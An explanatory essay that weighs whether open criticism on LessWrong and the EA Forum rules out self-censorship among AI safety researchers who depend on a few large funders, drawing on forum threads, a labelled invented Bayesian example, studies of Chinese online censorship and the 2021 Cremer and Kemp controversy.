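# Whether open disagreement on AI safety forums rules out self-censorship

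## The forums, their funders, and the claim that critics there speak freely

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public discussion sites. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, use them to publish research, argue about strategy and criticise each other's organisations. Such criticism is frequent, and readers vote a good deal of it up. Some people conclude that nobody on these sites is afraid to speak. Others, including longtime contributors, think that worry about funders and employers stops people from writing some of the most useful criticism.

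### Who writes there, and how the voting works

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. The LessWrong team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a hub for AI safety researchers. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, according to LessWrong's FAQ. The EA Forum is a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and AI safety is one of its main causes, alongside global health and animal welfare.

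Some forum readers help decide who gets grants. Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs LessWrong, announced a grant programme called Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a charitable funding platform, puts the programme's first round at about $45 million and lists Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's earliest and most prolific contributors, among the people who evaluate applications. Employers also read the sites. The EA Forum welcomes job advertisements because people have found good applicants there. So colleagues, possible employers and possible funders may all see the same post.

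Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. The total karma a user has earned from everything they write sets the strength of their own votes. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote counts for one or two points. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, counts for one point from a newcomer, six from someone with 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000 and sixteen at 500,000. The LessWrong page by jimrandomh and others has the same numbers. Newer and higher-scoring posts appear higher on the front page. Comments also have separate buttons for agreement, which don't affect karma or what readers see first, according to the EA Forum's user manual.

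In the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, the moderators call voting "generally private" and say that even administrators do not know who voted on what, though they reserve the right to check if they suspect mass downvoting or one person voting through two accounts. LessWrong also hides voters' names. The most heavily weighted votes are less anonymous, since few people could move a quiet comment by twelve points with one vote.

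Members have argued about the vote weighting for years. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting the karma system*, worried that it lets a small and already like-minded group decide what everyone else sees. MichaelStJules pointed out in the replies that a single strong downvote from an established member can push a post off the front page. Stefan Schubert wanted a wider gap between old and new users because he thought the best-informed users' opinions were worth more. Habryka thought the censorship worry rarely mattered on LessWrong, because many of the most active voters use a page that lists every post and a negative score draws slightly more attention than a low one. Charles He raised a risk to careers rather than karma. He said he was happy to attack the EA Forum's top-ranked user on matters of substance, but called that choice "wildly not career optimal".

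Critics can also lose karma. In a 2025 *Poll* on whether votes should scale with karma, Bob Jacobs reported that his older posts were downvoted and he lost voting power after he argued against "HBD" ("human biodiversity", a label for claims about innate differences between races).

Both sites make disputes about the community somewhat less visible. LessWrong files them as personal blog posts, which the front page hides by default. The EA Forum gave posts about the EA community a default handicap of 25 points, so that only well-liked ones surfaced, according to the version of its *How to use the Forum* that it replaced in April 2022.

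Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum don't have to post under their real names. A LessWrong account requires a username, an email address and a password. The EA Forum allows pseudonyms and even several accounts per person, and it forbids users to reveal who is behind a pseudonym. But its moderators can see the IP address behind a post in serious cases, and they reserve the right to explain a ban in public even if doing so endangers someone's anonymity. They also discourage routine use of throwaway accounts. In *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, they added that they would start flagging anonymous accusations made without evidence, with a reminder that anyone can write such a thing. This rule is sensible for readers, but it puts anonymous critics at a disadvantage if they can't show evidence without revealing who they are.

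### One very large funder

Most of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It draws mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By Manifund's count, Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Adding up the listed figures puts Coefficient at roughly 70 percent of the year's total, though several of the figures are guesses and some money appears twice. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives slightly different numbers for technical safety work, security and fieldbuilding: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025.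 A little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the number of funders matters less than whether anyone could replace the main one if it withdrew, and that for many grantees nobody could. Lewars, who advises large donors and admits to an interest in the matter, has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Asking this is ordinary prudence in any field that depends on grants, but it is also what one would expect if people were softening their opinions, and the anecdote alone is not enough to tell which was happening.

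This dependence appears to be loosening. Manifund projects that in 2026 Coefficient will give a little over half of the total, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and Longview $200 million. Not all the alternatives are independent, though. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which until now distributed the money of another donor, Jaan Tallinn. More money may come from Anthropic, the AI company that went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Money from these donors would bring another complication, because it comes from a company whose conduct AI safety researchers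 are supposed to scrutinise.

A grant can depend on what its recipient says in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The case does not show retaliation against a critic, because the fund cited its values, not criticism of a funder.

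### What counts as self-censorship

People self-censor when they hold back a view they think is relevant because they expect to be penalized for stating it. A chilling effect occurs when someone's power over others makes them willing to say less, whether or not that person threatens anyone or wants the effect.

A researcher on a yearly grant might have doubts about the funder's favourite research programme and never write about them. The researcher may have dropped the doubts on reflection, been busy with deadlines, lost interest, decided that nobody would listen, or feared that criticism would put the grant's renewal at risk. Only the last of these is self-censorship, but forum readers can't tell which reason applies because in each case there is no post.

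Under these definitions, someone who stays quiet because they wrongly expect a penalty is still self-censoring, but the remedy is then reassurance rather than reform. A chilling effect can also occur without anyone meaning to discourage criticism. The grantmaker in the example may sincerely love criticism and have said so often.

### The argument that fear cannot be widespread

There is a decent case that fear of speaking openly is rare or imaginary. Posts criticising the field's best-known organisations and its biggest funder appear all the time, many under real names. In a signed essay on the EA Forum, for example, Lewars argues that the dominant grantmaker needs a rival. Readers upvote such posts, and since votes are secret, nobody has to upvote out of politeness. The members whose votes count most are mostly long-standing insiders, who could bury a post they hated but evidently often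 don't. The critics gain karma, stronger votes and a reputation for clear thinking.

People learn what is dangerous by watching what happens to others, and on these forums they see critics doing well. Anyone still nervous can open a pseudonymous account in half a minute. So fear cannot be widespread, and a person who reports it has probably generalised from one bad experience.

In February 2022, Evan Gaensbauer wrote in an EA Forum post, *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, that he had long wanted to write many articles about how the movement could do better, and that only a culture of fear was stopping him. He complained that any suggestion that an organisation could improve struck someone as attempted sabotage. He and a friend, both with about a decade in the movement, had imagined telling an employee of an EA organisation that 60 percent of its work could not be done better, that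 20 percent could do with some tweaking, and that they were merely curious about the reasons for the remaining 20 percent. The friend thought that one "might be able to get away with that, but it would be hard". Gaensbauer also cited a recent post about two researchers who had been pressured not to publish a critical paper. He wrote that he was shocked that the movement's leaders and biggest grantmakers were shocked by it.

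Oddly for such a complaint, he wrote, "It's not that I'm afraid of how others will respond"; dealing with the hostility was "too much of a hassle". This still counts as self-censorship by the definition above, though only just, because he meant the hassle of other people's hostility and not the work of writing. He named no organisation, described no incident of his own, and conceded that a post without specifics might not help.

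The replies were polite and mostly puzzled. The highest-scoring reply, with 41 points to the post's 30, came from a user called Lumpyproletariat, who had upvoted the post but had never encountered the phenomenon and had always seen people take critics seriously. Lumpyproletariat asked anyone who had felt a chilling effect to give details, by private message if necessary. Nobody in the thread reported a case of retaliation. That counts somewhat against Gaensbauer, but less than it seems to, because the most frightened witnesses could reply privately.

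Mauricio, another commenter, gave reasons for doubt. Staff at several organisations had spoken freely about their own failings. One group had taken substantial criticism to an organisation, which listened respectfully, and substantial reforms followed. Some public criticism had also been well received. Mauricio asked why people who feared retaliation didn't write anonymously. Mauricio also asked what "hard" meant, since an organisation that ignores advice is a much smaller problem than one that withholds professional opportunities from the people who offer it.

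A third doubter, D0TheMath, suspected miscommunication or irrational fear and asked for survey data. D0TheMath also suggested that Gaensbauer write his articles anyway, and offered to bet $10 at odds of 1 to 10 that, unless the arguments were bad, each of five articles would have zero karma or better a week after publication. If that meant risking $10 to win $1, it implies about 91 percent confidence. The bet has the merit of being checkable, but it would test only whether strangers downvote an article. Gaensbauer had complained of hostility, which can arrive in comments, in private messages or at work while the score stays positive.

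Matthew Dahlhausen instead blamed apathy. In his experience, organisations seldom attack critics who do not share their outlook; they ignore them, and the critics give up after a few attempts. If he was right, some of what people call fear is discouragement, which is a different but real loss to the movement. Gaensbauer returned to the thread in early 2023, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. He declared himself vindicated but added no new incidents.

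The doubters gave better evidence in the thread, because they described things they had seen while he mostly described a mood. But two of them also acknowledged the limits of what they had seen. D0TheMath admitted having little first-hand experience with large EA organisations, and even less of criticising them. The people who speak may not be the ones at risk, since someone in that position can truthfully report that critics do well and still know nothing about how a grantee fares after criticising its funder.

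Mauricio's reservation was that the well-received criticism in those examples was mostly private, about tactics, or careful not to single anyone out. Mauricio expected significantly more defensiveness towards public criticism of particular people, organisations or their values, and thought a higher bar for it might even be healthy. If that is right, a forum can welcome plenty of criticism on subjects where criticism was never risky, while its upvoted dissent contains very little about riskier subjects.

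## How much visible criticism can prove

A signed post attacking a funder proves that one person was willing to sign it. If such posts would appear about as often whether everyone felt free to speak or some people were keeping quiet, they are weak evidence about whether other people are afraid.

What visible criticism can prove depends largely on the kind of suppression in question. Under blanket suppression, criticism of any kind harms anyone who voices it. Under selective suppression, it harms only some people, or only those who criticize on certain subjects. For example, a tenured professor who has never applied for a grant can publish a scathing essay about a funder, while a researcher whose salary runs out in March unless that funder renews it reads the essay and keeps quiet. Subjects can differ in the same way. Disagreeing about forecasting methods may carry little risk, while criticizing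 the conduct of a named grantmaker may be risky.

### An invented example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

P(S given E) / P(F given E) = P(S) / P(F) × P(E given S) / P(E given F)

Here S is suppression, F is freedom and E is the evidence, meaning the critical posts. P(S) / P(F) is a reader's odds of suppression against freedom before looking at the forum. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the posts are under suppression with how probable they are under freedom. A ratio close to 1 leaves the reader's odds almost unchanged, while one close to 0 nearly rules out suppression.

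These numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 people could write a critical post about a funder. Of these, 200 are independent of it and 800 depend on it for money or work. In each group, 10 percent have a serious criticism, which makes 20 independent critics and 80 dependent ones. Each critic who feels free to publish has a 25 percent chance of doing so within the year, because people are busy.

If everyone feels free to post, the expected total is 25 critical posts in the year, 5 from independents and 20 from dependants. If fear cuts the dependants' rate to a fifth, they write 4 posts, the independents still write 5, and the expected total is 9. Under blanket suppression that cuts everyone's rate to a twenty-fifth, the expected total is 1.

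A reader then notices at least six critical posts in a year. The probability of this in each state comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how a count varies when many people each have a small, independent chance of adding to it. The table also includes a milder and a harsher version of selective suppression. Its fourth column gives the probability of the state in that row after the reader has seen the posts, assuming that state and freedom were equally likely beforehand.

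| State | Expected posts | Chance of at least six | Probability afterwards | Share by dependants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone free | 25 | 1.00 | – | 80% |
| Dependants post at four fifths of the free rate | 21 | 1.00 | 50% | 76% |
| Dependants post at a fifth | 9 | 0.88 | 47% | 44% |
| Dependants never post | 5 | 0.38 | 28% | 0% |
| Everyone posts at a twenty-fifth | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.06% | 80% |

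So six critical posts favour freedom over blanket suppression by nearly 1,700 to 1, but over selective suppression by only about 1.13 to 1. Someone who reads a few fierce posts can be confident that the forum does not silence everyone, but should not be as confident that it silences nobody.

Public arguments about selective suppression may get nowhere because both sides can cite the same critical posts and have little reason to change their minds. A reader who starts out 90 percent sure of selective suppression should still be 89 percent sure after seeing the posts, and one who starts at 10 percent should end at 9.

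How much six posts can show depends on how much criticism dependants withhold. If they withhold only a little, six posts provide no evidence either way, but the harm is also small because most of the criticism is still published. Six posts are moderate evidence against the possibility that dependants never post criticism, though a single critical post by a known dependant would be better evidence because it would rule that out. The difficult cases are in between, where much of the criticism is missing but plenty is still visible.

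The Poisson formula also assumes that critics decide independently of one another, which real critics don't. A scandal or one bold post can prompt several more posts within a week. Such clustering would make a year with six posts less unlikely under blanket suppression than the table suggests, so the 0.06 percent should not be taken literally. But the gap between the two kinds of suppression is so wide that it would probably remain even with a good deal of clustering.

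### Why the authors matter more than the total

Readers can learn more from an exact count of posts than from "at least six" only if they already know how many people have a serious criticism. In the example, 100 people do and the expected number of posts under freedom is 25, so a count of exactly nine favours selective suppression over freedom by about 900 to 1. But if only 36 people have a serious criticism, the expected number under freedom is also nine. On a real forum, nobody knows how many people hold a criticism they haven't published, so nobody can say how many posts are missing.

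The mix of authors is more useful. Dependants make up 80 percent of the critics, so they write 80 percent of the critical posts when everyone posts freely. If selective suppression cuts their posting to a fifth of the free rate, their share drops to 44 percent. Suppose the reader looks up who wrote the nine posts and finds that four came from people who depend on the funder. That split is about 16 times more likely under selective suppression than when everyone posts freely, so a reader who began at even odds would now put the probability of selective suppression at 94 percent. The reader doesn't need to know how many critics there are, because doubling their number in both groups doubles the posts without changing the shares.

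This calculation assumes that dependants are as likely as independents to have a serious criticism. They may be less likely, because people tend to seek money from funders whose outlook they share. If only 2 percent of the dependants had a criticism, instead of 10 percent, a forum without self-censorship would produce 5 posts from independents and 4 from dependants, the same mix that looked like a sign of fear. Dependants may also have more to criticise, because they see the funder at close range. In that case, a 44 percent share would reflect even more silence than in the example. Private polls can help because they reach people who never post.

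Readers often can't tell who depends on whom for a job or funding. A pseudonym hides the author's employer, and someone with no grant today may be hoping for one next year. Still, evidence about who speaks is more useful than a longer list of critical posts.

The same arithmetic applies to subjects if, say, 800 of the possible criticisms concern a funder's grants to particular people and 200 concern its published research. A forum can then be full of good arguments about the research while the grants go largely undiscussed. A combined total would not show this, just as it does not show a shortage of dependent authors.

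### What upvotes add

Votes seem to show agreement that people won't express in writing, because a vote is secret and takes a second, while a serious post takes hours or days and usually carries a name. A grantee who would never write against a funder can safely upvote someone who does. If criticism of the funder gets many upvotes but few of the people affected by its decisions write any, one natural explanation is that they agree with the criticism and are hiding it.

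High scores on critical posts are poor evidence that people feel free to criticize. In the invented example, 100 people have a serious criticism whether or not the dependants are frightened. If they all share the same complaint and upvote every post that makes it, each such post gets about as many votes under selective suppression as under freedom. The votes give some idea of how many people hold the view, which a count of posts does not, but they don't show how many of those people would dare to write it down.

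Karma is a rough measure even of agreement, because one person's vote can count for several points. About seventeen people with 1,000 karma each can give a post 100 points by voting strongly. Posts about the community also have an unusually wide appeal. Few readers can judge a technical paper on the inner workings of neural networks, but almost everyone has an opinion about how an organisation treats its staff or spends its money. Most people who enjoy reading an argument never write one, so criticism of organisations can collect many votes but have few authors even on a forum where nobody is afraid.

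An upvote need not mean agreement. In a comment on a 2021 analysis of EA Forum votes, steve2152 reported often upvoting posts they disagreed with and downvoting only posts they thought nobody should have written. If many readers vote like that, a critic's high score shows that the audience tolerates criticism, but it is weak evidence that readers privately agree.

*Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* (FJehn, 2021) covered roughly 5,000 posts up to March 2021. FJehn adjusted each post's karma for how active the forum was in the month it was published, and rated posts as controversial if they had many votes split evenly between up and down. Several of the best-received posts criticised ideas or institutions, including one that set out concerns about Giving Green, a group that recommends climate charities. But many of the most controversial posts also seemed to criticise organisations,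 norms or individuals. FJehn had expected the controversial posts to be about partisan politics, and wondered whether the critical posts that fared badly were less carefully written, but hadn't read most of them.

Anyone who cites the successes as proof that critics do well is selecting only the best outcomes. Someone deciding whether to publish a critical post doesn't know in advance how it will be received.

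Praise for critics makes up for part of the risk of speaking, and may persuade a grantee who is only a little worried to speak. Other things being equal, a forum that praises its critics should have less self-censorship than one that is hostile to them. But praise helps least the people with the most at stake. An independent critic gets all of it without risking a grant, and most of the people giving it have no say in whether a grantee's funding continues.

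### Criticism left up, protests taken down

Researchers have measured selective suppression on Chinese social media. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected nearly 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded the posts before the censors could read them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, including a dissident artist, the one-child policy and an online video game. The researchers drew a random sample of about 127,000 posts for closer study.

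The researchers had rated the topics beforehand by how politically sensitive they seemed, but the ratings predicted censorship only weakly. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16 percent on the least. Whether people were discussing an event with "collective action potential" was a much better predictor. King and colleagues used this term for offline protests and crowds, people who had organised them in the past, and nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to them before. They identified 87 sudden surges of discussion and traced each to an event. During surges about collective action, censors removed a share of posts that was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During surges about government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower than usual.

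They then compared posts that criticised the state with posts that supported it. For three events involving collective action (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou), censors removed about 80 percent of both kinds. For the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, they removed about 10 percent of both kinds. Censors left up a post that accused a named city government of shameless greed and said its officials all kept mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on housing. They were less tolerant of criticism of the censors themselves, which they removed at a high rate all the time.

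This first study could observe only posts that had reached the web, and many Chinese sites hold some posts back for review. So King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, ran an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 different posts, written by native speakers, in three rounds between April and July 2013. They randomly assigned accounts to attack or defend the government over a protest. The sites held 40 percent of the posts for review, and 63 percent of those never appeared. Writing about a collective action event raised the risk of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Attacking the government instead of supporting it made almost no difference to that risk.

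Chinese censors gave even President Xi Jinping little special protection. In December 2013 he queued for steamed buns at an ordinary Beijing restaurant, and people online used the visit to argue about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts about it and estimated that censors removed 18 percent of the posts critical of Xi and 14 percent of the supportive ones, a difference well within the margin of error. They suggested that criticism was useful to the leadership because angry posts reveal which local officials are corrupt or incompetent enough to cause trouble.

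A visitor who browsed these sites in 2011 would have found thousands of genuine, furious posts about officials and might have concluded, quite wrongly, that people in China could say what they liked online.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) disputed where the 2013 study drew the line between permitted and forbidden speech. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, they pointed out that many of the posts in the study coincided with campaigns in which the state was asking the public to criticise its policy proposals. The study may therefore have mixed invited and uninvited criticism, and they argued for a more cautious version of its thesis. Their objection is a good one and applies well beyond China, because an organisation's tolerance of criticism it requested is weak evidence of how it would respond to criticism it didn't want.

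In a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, found that censors tended to tolerate complaints about poor public services and block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. They were much more likely to censor criticism that combined the two. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used leaked documents from a social media company to study which users it reported to the government, and found that the author often mattered more than the content. The state allowed open debate while closely watching influential people outside the Party. These accounts differ on whether the event, the content or the speaker matters most, but they all describe selective suppression.

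Many posts appeared on Chinese social media even about the subjects that censors targeted. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) searched 13.2 billion posts published between 2009 and 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter. Its keywords turned up 382,000 posts on violent conflicts between the public and the authorities and over 2.5 million on protests. These totals are too high, because only 31 to 50 percent of the posts that the researchers sampled in each category covered an actual event, and censors later deleted some of the posts in the data. The number left is still very large. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found that social media helped protests and strikes spread between cities from 2009 to 2017 despite the censorship. Since many posts can appear even under heavy suppression, a large number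 of posts on a question would not show that it was safe to discuss.

The comparison with AI safety forums has serious limits. The Chinese state jails people, whereas a funder may decline to renew a grant, and the disappointed grantee can then apply elsewhere or change jobs. The Chinese studies show that loud, harsh criticism can coexist with selective suppression, but they give no reason to think it does on LessWrong or the EA Forum.

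Researchers can also observe state deletion more easily than self-censorship. King and colleagues could calculate removal rates because they had saved copies of posts before they were deleted, but they couldn't save posts that people decided not to write. They acknowledged that their method missed self-censorship, and thought its most important omissions were probably violence, threats and the silence these cause. They may have missed a lot of self-censorship, since Qin and colleagues describe the punishment of users in China as a way of making people censor themselves. The same method would miss any posts that people on the forums never submitted, so someone would have to ask them in private what they had decided not to write.

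## The 2021 paper whose authors were warned about funders

Occasionally someone publishes a criticism and also reports being advised not to. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp did this in December 2021, two months before Gaensbauer wrote about a culture of fear. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Both institutes studied existential risks, roughly those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

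### What the paper argued

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that their field was dominated by an inadequate school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". They traced it to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond ordinary human biology. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the very long run. Together, these beliefs imply that an advanced future could contain so much value that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe, and that exceptional measures might be justified to prevent that.

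Much of the argument concerns the definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI, counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as one. Cremer and Kemp objected that this puts nuclear extinction in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. They thought few people would accept that. In one survey they cited, under 24 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. They granted that an unusual view may still be correct, but thought it risky for a field concerned with all of humanity to rely on one. They proposed studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, learning from established risk research, and giving citizens a say in policy.

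The paper was mostly about ideas, but it also said that the techno-utopian outlook seemed to appeal to important funders, and gave Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as its example. A footnote listed Open Philanthropy's grants, including over $14 million to FHI. Cremer was therefore criticising the ideas of her institute's director and of a man who helped run one of its funders. That was risky for an early-career researcher, although the paper did not accuse Open Philanthropy of misconduct.

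### What readers told the authors before publication

Cremer and Kemp posted the paper online on 28 December 2021. Cremer announced it in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), and called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical.

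By Cremer's account, many of these readers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Others alleged poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some said the critique was invalid because the EA community was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism. The same people, she wrote, then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. If she reported them accurately, they believed both that the community was open to criticism and that criticizing it could put funding at risk. These beliefs are compatible, since someone can think their colleagues are fair-minded and still not want to risk offending a donor.

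The people who gave these warnings, often senior scholars, said in private that any critique of central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She was reporting that people were afraid of retaliation, not that a funder had retaliated.

She did report that the authors had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over disputes about whether to publish. Many people privately thanked them for the paper and said they would not have dared to write it themselves. Some who agreed with it asked not to be named. The authors also considered publishing anonymously.

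Cremer gave more detail a year later in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Some readers had feared that the authors' institutions might vanish. She had received a dozen private messages from people who thanked her or admitted to keeping quiet, including one who had been "too cowardly" to post for fear of being "canceled". Another claimed to have criticised the system and said that "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded".

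The sender of the last message alleges actual retaliation but doesn't say who made the decision or which grant was at stake. Readers also can't check whether the application was simply weak, and the applicant may not have known either, since a grantmaker can turn down a critic for ordinary reasons.

### How funders and other readers replied

Cremer's post drew 313 comments. Several people with influence over grants replied reassuringly. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, said he was sorry about the pressure and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism. One grantmaker wrote that such criticisms "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any of their funding decisions. Another reply stated that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, expressed interest in funding critiques.

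Many commenters thought the paper was weak. One, whose comment scored 124 points, said it misrepresented Bostrom, who had discussed mass surveillance as a possible response if technology made the devastation of civilisation very likely, and had described the dangers of surveillance at length. Others thought the paper tried to cover too much. One commenter disagreed with most of the paper but still found the reports of pressure troubling.

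A user called Rubi asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined" and what trying to prevent publication had involved. Rubi also argued that if wrong arguments would do harm if people believed them, funders had a responsibility "to reduce their reach". David Manheim objected that this would give funders "a huge and dictatorial responsibility". Rubi later clarified that the point was general and that this paper did not justify cutting anyone's funding.

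Rubi is right that nobody is owed money for bad work, but the commenters disagreed about whether this paper was bad, and an author can't be sure beforehand which side a grantmaker will take. Adam Gleave, who recommended grants, promised to treat criticism of orthodoxy as a strong positive, but only if it was "well argued". That condition is reasonable, but a nervous grantee could still worry about failing to meet it.

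Aaron Gertler made the fullest case against the fear. He had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for three years and was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, which he disclosed. He distinguished support for writing the paper, which he thought the authors had mostly received, from support for its arguments. The authors had asked people for criticism, and those people had provided it. He agreed that any opposition to writing the paper was a problem, and was angry that reviewers had accused the authors of bad intentions.

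Gertler found it inconceivable that Open Philanthropy would cut off FHI over one paper, since the institute had dozens of researchers and had received a steady flow of new grants from it. Open Philanthropy had also supported dozens of AI organisations, which he assumed employed hundreds of thinkers, and he suspected that some of them had written something contrary to its agenda. He added that Open Philanthropy could not cut CSER's funding, because CSER did not appear in its grants database.

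He was glad that Cremer and Kemp had admitted the fear might be unfounded, but he had seen many others reason that "these concerns could be real, therefore they are real". He had attended two gatherings of EA leaders and heard many private conversations among senior people and big funders. Some had responded badly to good criticism, and some had passed up opportunities because they worried too much about being criticised, but he still couldn't imagine the people he knew defunding someone over a solid critique. He had looked for proof of retaliation because he wanted to know if his work was "built on sand", and had found only vague accusations, even from people who had left the community. He acknowledged that he was more trusting than most and might have missed things that would appall him.

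Given Gertler's argument, Open Philanthropy probably would not have punished FHI. The argument is less relevant to Cremer's own prospects, because an institute can keep its grants while one of its junior researchers fails to get another job. It also covers only one funder. The scholars had mentioned Open Philanthropy as an example, and CSER had a wealthy co-founder, Jaan Tallinn.

Cremer largely agreed with him. She and Kemp had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite of what they feared. But she wrote that some of them had influence over the funding and jobs of more junior researchers, and had acted on their fear. Open Philanthropy might behave well while people further down the hierarchy did harm by assuming that it wouldn't. She asked how anyone could prevent that.

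### Whether the warnings happened as described

Cremer did not name the people who had warned her, so some commenters doubted the story. Lukas Gloor at first found it hard to believe that anyone had cited funding as a reason not to criticise central figures, and thought only "cartoon villains" would say such a thing. A user called Joey replied that he had heard this reason several times from different people. Gloor then had a call with Cremer, and what she told him in confidence convinced him that established people had discouraged publication because of funding. He added that this case involved a specific combination of circumstances and that not every part of EA was under the same pressure.

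Another user, RAB, had suspected exaggeration and asked to hear from someone who knew Cremer's work. Cremer's former adviser at FHI vouched for her good intentions but had no first-hand knowledge of the reviewers' conversations. RAB then became less suspicious. When Gloor looked for a denial, none of the reviewers had publicly disputed or confirmed Cremer's account.

Émile Torres, a writer who had become a fierce public opponent of longtermism, had worked with Kemp on an early draft. When this came out, some commenters wondered whether it explained the hostile reception. Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, replied that she had joined in December 2020 and that she and Kemp had parted with Torres because they wanted a very different tone and content. She said that the readers who objected to publication had not known about the earlier collaboration. She acknowledged that one reason they didn't keep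 Torres as a co-author was how people were likely to react to Torres's name. If her account is right, dislike of Torres does not explain the warnings.

Charles He, who said he knew little about the matter, suggested another explanation by inventing a story about a different organisation. In it, a research director thinks a new employee's paper is bad but talks about funding instead of saying so, to avoid making an enemy. Something like this could have happened in some of Cremer's conversations. The warning would then be an excuse rather than a sign of fear, but an author who believed it would still have a reason to keep quiet.

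Cremer later wrote that people in EA had "so far been kind" to her since publication. She thought they had become more aware of the risk of self-censorship, and hoped her example would show others that speaking up was "not so bad". After FTX collapsed, she still refused to name the people she criticised, because she wanted the debate to be about incentives rather than individuals. Cremer and Kemp (2024) made the same case as the paper in *Democratising Risk*, a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

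### What the case is evidence of

The authors signed the paper, hundreds of comments followed, and people who controlled grants publicly welcomed it. This is hard to reconcile with blanket suppression. Because Open Philanthropy partly funded Cremer's institute, the case also rules out the most extreme form of selective suppression, in which nobody who depends on a funder ever criticises that funder.

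One commenter, Peter Slattery, was fairly relaxed about the episode because nobody had forced the authors to do anything and the paper was now out. Another commenter called this reasoning a catch-22. If a paper appears, people conclude that there was no censorship, and if it doesn't appear, they never hear about it. Readers know about these warnings only because Cremer and Kemp ignored them. They would see the same single case whether one pair of authors had been warned and published anyway, or twenty pairs had been warned and nineteen had given up.

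Gertler's failure to find proof of retaliation is decent evidence that retaliation was rare, because a punished critic has a grievance and perhaps some emails, and may talk after leaving the field. The same failure is much weaker evidence that fear of retaliation was rare. When an author abandons a draft on a colleague's advice, there is no wrongdoing by a funder to expose. But a field in which nobody had abandoned a draft would look the same from outside, so the lack of further known cases doesn't show that hidden ones exist.

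Fear of retaliation can keep people quiet even if no funder would ever retaliate, because they act on the risk they perceive. Suppose a researcher thinks a critical paper has a 10 percent chance of losing them their next grant, and that losing the grant would be twenty times as bad as publishing would be good. The expected loss is twice the gain, so the researcher doesn't publish. The true chance may be zero, but the researcher won't find that out without publishing.

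Senior colleagues also have reason to warn too often. Nobody is likely to notice if they discourage a harmless paper, but their staff may lose their jobs if they encourage a paper and a donor leaves. So honest people could sustain a false belief about a funder for years. The public assurances under Cremer's post were useful for that reason, though they came after she had taken the risk.

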